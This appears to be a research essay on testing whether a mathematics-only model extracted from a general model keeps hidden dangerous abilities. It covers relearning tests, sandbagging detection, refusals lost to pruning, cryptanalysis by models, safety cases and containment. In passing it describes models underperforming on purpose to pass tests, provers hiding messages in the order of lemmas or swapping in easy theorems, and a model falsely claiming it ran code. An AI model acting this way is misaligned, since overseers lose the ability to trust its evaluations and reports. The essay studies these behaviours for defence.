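A model that has lost facts may still be able to reason with them when they are in the prompt. Researchers can test this by including the facts and checking whether the model completes the task, which then requires only reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this test on models trained on data filtered to remove most of the relevant biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

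O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. But no model withstood fine-tuning on the subject combined with a prompt containing the answer.

Those questions test reading more than reasoning. Testing a mathematics model requires harder ones, such as asking how much of a substance remains after an hour, given a set of reaction rates. Any model that can solve word problems can probably answer some of these. If it can't answer any, the experimenter should check whether it can answer purely mathematical questions about passages of the same length, since it may simply be bad at using long prompts.

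Supplying facts can help a model even within mathematics. Chung and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 a tool for searching a library of Lean theorems, along with 100 examples of its use, and the model solved 48 of 186 university-level problems. In 36 of the 48 proofs, it used at least one theorem that it had never produced in any run without the tool. Its own knowledge of theorems had been limiting what it could prove, and a mathematics model might benefit in the same way from a search tool for chemistry.

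If a model still fails when given the facts it needs, it has lost more than knowledge, at least for the tasks tested. If it succeeds, it may still have forgotten every fact, but the extraction has removed only the part of the ability that reference material can replace.

### Relearning tests

Fine-tuning can show how close a model is to regaining an ability, which prompts can't do because they leave the weights unchanged. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes a model's existing abilities very little, and that more fine-tuning can bring back an ability that seems to be gone.

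Later studies of unlearning have mostly agreed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on dangerous biology and computer security after modest fine-tuning. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorised secret returned after one to three training steps, while the unedited model took two steps to reach the same level. *BLADE* (2026) acknowledges that its new unlearning method works less well when the model trains on the forgotten material again.

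A relearning test for an extracted model could go as follows:

1. Divide the material on an unwanted subject into a training part and a test part that share no questions or specific facts. Otherwise, the model can pick up the answers during the test.
2. Prepare several kinds of training data: texts on the subject, questions and answers in the style of the test, and unrelated text.
3. Fine-tune with budgets that increase tenfold, for example from 100,000 tokens to 100 million.
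4. At each budget, try several learning rates, both with all the weights and with LoRA, and keep the best result. An attacker would do the same.
5. Repeat with different random seeds.
6. Check that the model can still learn at all. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* warns that a model whose general ability has collapsed can look resistant.

The second step matters because hidden knowledge can return after training on one kind of data but not another. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on harmless sentences with the same grammatical form as the forgotten ones restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates. In one comparison, harmless text on the same topic restored nothing even after many updates. The secret in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* did not return during 50 steps of training on background text, but it returned immediately when the model trained on the secret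 itself.

Published tests retrain models on very different amounts of data. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject in their larger GRAM experiments, while *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the ability with much more data than they used.

O'Brien and colleagues first trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they removed documents about biological threats, using a list of keywords and in some cases a small classifier to check the flagged documents. The strongest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The attack was then 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on scientific papers about the removed subjects, done twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA.

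The filtered models were still resistant at the end of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues report more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods that alter a finished model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also restored much of the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but had no effect on the filtered models.

This is strong evidence that teaching a model a subject it never learned is much harder than recovering one that was suppressed. But the models were fairly weak and had not been trained to follow instructions, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not much for an attacker who can already manage 100. They think good training data may be harder to get, since producing the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost more than $200,000.

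### Comparison with models that never had the ability

A relearning budget means little by itself, because a model also learns things it never knew. For example, in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on web text after removing the fifth that looked most medical. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level fastest.

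| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed | Multiple of the filtered baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered baseline | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtered, then suppressed after training with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtered, with suppression throughout training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The filtered baseline in the first row caught up in fewer than 150,000 tokens, so catching up in 150,000 tokens is not proof that medical knowledge had survived. One reason may be that predicting a medical paper depends partly on its style, which a model can learn from a few examples. A relearning test should therefore measure how accurately the model answers questions as well as how well it predicts text.

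The table also shows that a direct test can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, RMU had raised the model's loss on medical exam answers above the unfiltered model's by nearly four times as much as filtering alone had, yet undoing RMU took only 50% more tokens than undoing filtering.

For mathematics, the filtered baseline would be a model of the same size and mathematical skill, trained on mathematics and just enough English to read the problems. Fine-tuning the randomly initialised model shows how much of the final score can come from the fine-tuning data alone.

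Suppose the unwanted subject is chemistry and each test question has four options. The source model scores 80%, and the target is 58%, which is a chance-corrected retention of 0.6. The table gives invented results for five extracted models, in millions of tokens needed to reach the target.

| Extracted model | Filtered baseline | Random model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | not reached by 1,000 | the ability was hidden |
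| 5 | 20 | not reached by 1,000 | something useful remained |
| 21 | 20 | not reached by 1,000 | as absent as in the baseline |
| 300 | 20 | not reached by 1,000 | harder to teach, for unknown reasons |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | the test is too easy |

In the first row, the extracted model needs only a hundredth of the baseline's tokens, so it can hardly be learning chemistry from the data. The second row is more ambiguous, because the model may have kept some chemistry or may just learn faster in general. The experimenter can tell which by teaching both models a set of invented facts that neither could have seen. If the extracted model also learns those four times as fast, its advantage doesn't come from retained chemistry.

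The third row is the result that extraction aims for, though it holds only for this subject, this target and these training data. In the fourth row, the model may have become bad at learning anything, in which case it would also be bad at learning the invented facts. If it learns them normally, something is obstructing chemistry specifically, as suppression during training seems to do in Glarou and Jaggi's models. The obstruction makes the model more durable, but an attacker may get around it with a method the test did not include. In the last row, even a random network reaches the target almost at once, so the questions probably have some pattern that gives away the answers.

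A difference between 21 and 20 million tokens is meaningful only if the experimenter knows how much baselines vary. Yang and Yeung retrained their baseline several times and found that the loss on individual facts could differ by about 0.93 nats between runs. When they set fixed pass marks, even the retrained models passed every test in only 1 of 45 cases. It is better to train several baselines and accept an extracted model that falls within their range.

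### How much the fine-tuning taught

The number of tokens is a crude measure, since some tokens teach much more than others. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs from the training data:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ\*)

Here ℓ is the loss on the answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average loss of the fully trained model θ\* on new questions. The excess description length (EDL) is the total extra loss from predicting answers before the model had finished learning.

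Suppose two models each train on 1,000 chemistry questions and end with a loss of 0.5 bits per answer. The first has a loss of 3 bits on the first 20 questions and 0.5 on the rest, so its EDL is 20 × 2.5 = 50 bits. The second improves steadily from 3 bits to 0.5, with an average of 1.75, so its EDL is 1,000 × 1.25 = 1,250 bits. The first model needed far less training to reach the same loss, so it probably had the ability already.

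The model may also have learned only the answer format from the first 20 questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer. EDL depends on the training method, so all the models compared must be trained the same way.

*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning, and training thousands or tens of thousands achieved 95%. So few parameters can't store much chemistry, so a large gain from training them suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

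Kane and colleagues used a similar limit to look for hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned only a random 3 to 25% of the trainable parameters and divided the resulting score by the score after unrestricted fine-tuning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for instance, sometimes generates false claims that it has run code, and other researchers had needed an extensive search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that the search had not found. The test fails if the percentage is too low for the model to learn any behaviour or high enough for it to learn every behaviour.

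### A prover whose general skills came back

Goedel-Prover-V2 is the best example of a strong mathematical model that regained a general skill. Training on 100 Lean search examples brought its score on general tool calls back up to 83.8%. A version that had also gone through reinforcement learning reached 85.8% after the same training.

These results come from little data but not from especially little training. Chung and colleagues repeated the 100 examples 128 times, so the total training was roughly the same as in one pass through 18,000 examples. The two runs therefore differed mainly in the variety of their data. The more varied data restored no more of the skill, as one would expect if the ability was hidden.

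One part of the skill, recognizing when not to make a tool call, was harder to recover. Accuracy on such cases rose from 21.7% after 100 examples to 49.2% after 18,000 and 67.1% after 120,000. Chung and colleagues think this is because every example included a tool call, so the model never saw a case where it shouldn't make one. An ability judged "hidden" overall can therefore include parts that the model still needs to be taught.

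Chung and colleagues also averaged the prover's weights with those of Qwen3-32B. As the share of Qwen3-32B increased, the model regained tool calling but got worse at proving theorems, and no mixture did both well. This is weaker evidence about what the prover retained, since the average includes weights from a model that can call tools.

The study had no filtered baseline, which here would be a prover built from a general model trained without any tool calls. That prover might also learn the format from 100 examples, because it could already read instructions and write code. I would be surprised if it reached 83.8%, but nobody has checked.

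### Deliberate underperformance

All these tests assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model might do badly on purpose, either because somebody trained it to or because the tendency arose by accident in training. An extracted model could inherit this tendency from its source model or teacher, though a small student that can do little except mathematics may be unable to tell that it is being tested.

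The ten failed attacks by Kane and colleagues suggest that prompting is a weak defence against deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning on correct answers is more promising because it trains the model to show what it can do. It also worked best in experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, whose password-locked models are a simple version of this behaviour. But researchers had trained those models to hide their abilities, and a tendency that arose during ordinary training might be harder to remove.

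Detection is at an early stage. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five of Kane and colleagues' models from their controls. Leaving part of a task undone, the behaviour closest to underperformance, was the hardest of the five behaviours to detect. When the researchers compared the five models with one another instead of with controls, even the model trained to leave work undone was slow to show that behaviour. They have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

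Someone could also design a model to pass a known set of tests. Yang and Yeung built models that lowered the scores of the answers they were supposed to forget by a fixed amount, and in 12 of 45 cases these models passed every test that did not involve further training. Deliberate concealment is another reason to include relearning tests and to keep some of the questions and training data secret from whoever builds the model.

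### The tests that mathematical models have faced

Most models extracted for mathematics have been tested for other abilities only with direct questions, and some haven't been tested for them at all. Dong and colleagues tested the mathematics half of DeepSeek-R1 on five other subjects, and Lim and colleagues tested their pruned models on science and programming. Leang and colleagues tested their small provers only on Lean. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models, but only on mathematics, so their results don't show how quickly other abilities would return.

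Apart from the theorem search in Goedel-Prover-V2, nobody appears to have tested a specialised mathematics model with the missing facts supplied. The tool-calling result for that prover is also the closest to a relearning test on a strong mathematical model, although its developers specialised it by further training and removed no part of it. Relearning tests with both a filtered baseline and a randomly initialised student exist only for much simpler models, which Lee and colleagues trained to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

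Limite would be a good model to test next, because it started from random weights and may really lack knowledge of most other subjects. The fine-tuning would take little compute, since O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs for models nearly seven times as large. The baseline would take more compute, because someone would have to train a second Limite on the same mathematics with the science removed from its web pages.

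## Deciding whether the extracted model is dangerous

An extracted model that still knows a lot of medieval history is not mathematics-only, but that knowledge doesn't make it dangerous. A purely mathematical model could still be dangerous if strong mathematical ability is enough to cause harm. A developer's claim that the model is not dangerous therefore rests on four premises, and the tests for hidden abilities address only two of them, absence and durability.

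| Premise | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: the model lacks every ability on a list of dangerous ones | It fails tasks that need those abilities | The list leaves out a danger |
| Durability: the abilities stay absent under expected use and tampering | It relearns them no faster than a filtered baseline | An attacker has more data than the testers had |
| Harmlessness: the remaining ability can't cause serious harm | It makes no progress on problems whose solution would be dangerous | Someone combines it with a better search program |
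| Containment: its outputs reach only people and systems that can use them safely | Only a proof checker's verdict leaves the machine | Someone steals the weights |

The claim needs different premises depending on who holds the weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model in any way, so containment is impossible and the other three premises must all hold. While the developer keeps the weights, strong containment can make up for the failure of another premise.

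A developer can judge durability only after specifying how much training data, how much compute and which tools an attacker is expected to use. A sensible upper limit on this tampering is the effort needed to teach the same ability to a public general model. If an attacker needs 50 million tokens of chemistry to make the mathematics model useful, but only 5 million to do the same with a public model, the attacker will choose the public model.

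### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. In the simplest kind for AI, developers argue that the model is unable to do serious harm even if nobody tries to stop it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as the main argument AI developers relied on at the time.

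The inability argument no longer holds for the leading general models, at least in computer security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still attributed past confidence in the models' safety to their limitations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Extraction is a way to make the inability argument hold again for a narrower model.

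*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways someone could cause unacceptable harm with the model if nothing restricted its use.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those attacks should be able to do.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks, and it still fails them.

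Red-teaming with fine-tuning can show that the extracted model is not dangerous only if fine-tuning reliably brings out any dangerous abilities, the model does not gain them through later learning or modification, and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Under these assumptions, the test addresses both whether dangerous abilities are absent and whether they will stay absent. It addresses whether the model's mathematical ability is itself harmless only if the red team thinks of attacks that require nothing but mathematics.

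*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for computer security. It starts from risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one example, the AI lets a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

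Goemans and colleagues evaluate the risk models that require the least skill, because they reason that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to pose a serious risk in the others. This reasoning is reasonable for a general model, whose abilities tend to rise together, but it could badly mislead someone assessing an extracted one. A mathematics-only model might fail every beginner's exercise because it knows nothing about web servers, yet find a flaw in a cipher that experts have missed.

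The template deals separately with novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance. The developer watches for them after release and revises the safety case if one appears. An attack that depends on new mathematics would probably count as novel. But Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, so monitoring is a poor safeguard for a mathematics model with public weights.

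*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes models with intrinsic limits, which can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies them, from capable models under restrictions, which are safe only if the restrictions hold and nobody steals the weights. It confusingly gives refusal training as an example of an intrinsic limit. Pruning and fine-tuning can both remove refusal, so it is a bad basis for judging an extracted model safe.

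All these arguments depend on a complete list of dangers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case built on red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that the model must not reach, but it does not claim that such a case would be sufficient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Extraction may remove dangers that nobody has listed, but testers cannot test for those directly. Broad tests on harmless subjects can help, because a model that has lost its knowledge of law, cookery, history and chemistry has probably also lost most of the unlisted dangers, apart from mathematical ones.

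### Capability thresholds in laboratory frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies typically use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards.

Neither Google nor OpenAI has a risk category for mathematics. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, evading oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include help with chemical and biological weapons, the capacity for sabotage, and automated research in domains where fast progress could threaten international security.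 Its examples of such domains are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

Google treats a model as an acceptable risk if it is below all of Google's capability levels. An extracted model that had really lost its biology, hacking, persuasion and agent skills might therefore pass without anyone closely examining its mathematical ability.

Whether a mathematics-only model crosses a cybersecurity threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. Google's threshold applies to any model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A mathematics-only model could cross it by breaking a widely used cipher, but assessors would notice only if they tested for this. OpenAI's High threshold gives two examples: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A model that finds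 a mathematical flaw in a cipher but leaves a person to write the attack fits neither example well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its framework, so its thresholds may change.

### The dangers of mathematical skill

Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to help an attacker. A digital signature, for instance, is secure only while attackers can't work out the private key from the public one. Someone who finds a faster method can weaken a system even if its software has no bugs.

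On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

The companies are withholding their methods and have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In practice, both now treat some mathematical ability as dangerous. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A practical attack on a cipher used across the internet could plausibly cause that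 much financial damage.

An earlier case is better documented. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks found with the general model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but not whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the intended security.

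HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The other attack was on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. Mythos made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far too many to collect in practice. Neither result affects systems now in use.

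These cases are evidence against the premise that a mathematics-only model is harmless. The central idea of the HAWK attack is a fact about a lattice, and a model can find such a fact without knowing how to break into a server. Removing knowledge of computer security from an extracted model would therefore leave this danger in place. Removing knowledge of cryptography might not help much either, because an attacker could describe the lattice without mentioning what it protects. A model with no knowledge of lattices or number theory would be safer in this respect, but it would also be poor at mathematics.

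One reply is that general models did this work, using many skills that extraction would remove. Before finding the HAWK attack, Mythos reviewed the literature and ran experiments in Python and Sage, a mathematics program. It worked as several agents that exchanged messages, and after one agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it. For AES, Mythos wrote about a billion tokens, and at first it insisted that the task was hopeless, until a researcher urged it to keep trying. An extracted model that couldn't read papers, write programs or act as an agent could not have done all this alone. Small mathematical models such as Limite are also much weaker at research questions than large general ones.

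The reply is convincing for today's small models but weak for the strong model that extraction is meant to produce. An attacker could use a public general model to read the literature, pose precise questions and run experiments, and leave only the hardest mathematical steps to the extracted model. The attacker might not need much expertise. The researcher who worked on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly advised on project management. Outsiders can't judge whether an extracted model could have found the December weaknesses, because the companies have not published the methods.

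Developers could test whether the extracted model makes it easier to break ciphers. Anthropic and academic partners built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for evaluating language models. A developer could run a public general model on it twice with the same tools and budget, once alone and once with the extracted model as an assistant. If the extracted model made no difference to the results, it would probably add little danger of this kind.

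Finding weaknesses also has benefits. Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers before publishing it, and no one had yet deployed the scheme. According to the joint statement, slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to give cryptographers access to a strong mathematical model, but not to publish its weights.

### Refusals lost in extraction

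Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests. Refusing is not a mathematical skill, so extraction may remove it along with other non-mathematical abilities. For example, neurons that only recognise requests for a nerve agent get low scores when the calibration set consists of algebra problems.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their safety score averages the rate of refusing unsafe prompts and the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that never refuses gets 0.5. The score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.73 to about 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. After correction for chance, the four models kept 29 to 64% of their original scores. The scores fell even though the calibration set contained harmful prompts with the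 original models' answers, which a purely mathematical set would not.

This extraction failed, because the models also kept at most 7% of their GSM8K scores. Some of the lost refusals may be garbled text, which would count as compliance because Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if its first 300 characters contained a typical refusal phrase.

How often a pruned model refuses harmful requests depends heavily on which parts are kept. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, switched off 30% of the input channels in parts of Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on prompts written to get round safety training. The model refused 32% of the time when the channels to keep were chosen at random and 38% when they were chosen for general importance. When the method also protected channels that were active on harmful prompts, the rate rose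 to 57%. Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model as perfect by definition, so these figures don't show how much pruning reduced refusals. Protecting these channels also conflicts with the goal of extracting only mathematics, because the model has to keep some understanding of harmful subjects to recognise them.

Pruning can also make a model refuse more. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7% to 93.2% and left the model's understanding of language intact, so the higher rate is not evidence that dangerous knowledge was removed. Because safety training can depend on very few neurons, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed those neurons during fine-tuning while training the rest of the model to behave safely without them. This reduced the success rate of some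 attacks by up to 90%. Refusals can survive pruning if the engineer works to preserve them, but a procedure that selects only for mathematics does nothing to protect them.

Mathematical fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. On harmful requests, a measure of compliance based on internal activations was strongly positive for s1.1-7B and strongly negative for the original Qwen model. In one example, s1.1-7B first recognised that a request was harmful, but gradually came to treat it as more acceptable as it reasoned, and then complied. Recovery training and distillation use the same kinds of data, so they may weaken refusals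 too. A distilled student may also pick up bad tendencies from its teacher.

Losing refusals matters mainly when dangerous abilities remain, hidden or visible, as they did in the mathematics half of DeepSeek-R1. A model that knows no chemistry will write nonsense if it agrees to design a nerve agent. The loss matters most in a hosted service, where refusals would stop many ordinary users. It matters less when the weights are public because, as Google notes, anyone who can modify a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards anyway.

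A developer could overlook a pruned model's loss of refusals. Google's rule for reassessing a later version's capabilities applies to new or greater capabilities, and a pruned version has neither. For a hosted mathematics model, a separate filter that rejects every non-mathematical request may work better than new refusal training, because the model itself then doesn't need to know what is harmful.

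### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, but not that the theorem is the right one to prove. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a controller keeps a power grid's frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. By mistake, the formal statement covers only moments when demand is both below 40 gigawatts and above 45. No such moment exists, so the theorem is true of every controller, including one that does nothing, and Lean accepts the proof. Realistic mistakes, such as leaving one kind of equipment failure out of the grid model, are harder to spot.

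*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, warns that formal proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is stated and that human experts often have to check the statement. Mythos took about a week to develop its AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A Lean proof might have saved them much of that time, but someone would still have had to check that the theorem described the cipher and the attack correctly. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key.

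The risk is greater if the prover also writes the formal statements, because it could replace a hard theorem with an easy one that looks similar. People or a separate system should therefore write the statements, and an expert should check them.

The kernel also doesn't check text outside the proof, such as comments or an explanation in English. Even a valid proof can carry a hidden message. If ten lemmas can appear in any order, their order can encode one of 3,628,800 messages, or almost 22 bits. That is a small amount, but thousands of proofs could together carry a long document. Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the proof, so the machine that checks them needs to be isolated.

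Finally, a correct proof can be dangerous. If there were a correct proof that a certain procedure breaks a widely used cipher in an hour, the kernel would rightly accept it. The harm would come from the procedure, and better checking would only make an attacker more confident that it works.

### Whether checked output makes extraction unnecessary

The argument for using a general model instead of an extracted one assumes that people write the theorems, the model searches for proofs on an isolated machine, and only the result, proved or not proved, leaves that machine. The model may know how to make a nerve agent, but users never see anything it writes, so safety doesn't depend on its refusals. A general model is also likely to be better at finding proofs, so extraction would reduce mathematical ability for little extra safety.

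One argument for saying no is that anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the checker, and an extracted model would then give them much less than a general one would. Another is that many users need more than a verdict. Mathematicians want to read the proof, and engineers whose theorem turns out to be false want to know why, so there will be pressure to show users more of the model's text.

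The isolated machine must also contain a model that may be very good at breaking out. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that as models become more autonomous, developers can rely less on denying them access to tools, because a highly autonomous model might obtain that access itself. A prover without agent or security skills would be much easier to contain.

The answer depends on whether the developer releases the weights. If the developer keeps them and runs only a proof service, strict containment provides most of the protection, and extraction is a useful second defence if it removes little mathematical ability. The proposals for guaranteed safe AI could use such a service, which weakens one of the main reasons for extraction. If the developer publishes the weights or gives them to customers, the checker provides no protection against misuse, and safety depends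 entirely on what the model can do.

### Release, restricted use or rejection

Here, restricted use means that the developer keeps the weights and controls what goes into and out of the model. A developer could decide as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the dangerous abilities, the level at which each would matter, the tampering to expect, and the public models that an attacker could use instead.
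2. Test for each ability with refusals removed and missing facts supplied, then run relearning tests against a filtered baseline. If an ability reaches its level, or returns much faster than in the baseline, don't publish the weights. Go to step 5.
3. Test a wide range of harmless subjects. If the model is still good at many of them, assess it as a general model, because it may also have kept dangers that are missing from the list.
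4. Test the mathematics on cryptography, both alone and in combination with a public general model. If the extracted model makes attacks on deployed systems noticeably easier, go to step 5. If it has passed every test by a comfortable margin, release it. The margin matters because nobody can recall published weights.
5. Allow restricted use if experts approve every theorem, the machine is isolated, only verdicts or inspected proofs leave it, and the weights are as secure as those of an equally dangerous general model.
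6. Reject the extracted model if the developer can't meet those conditions, or if the source model could do the same work under the same restrictions with no more risk.
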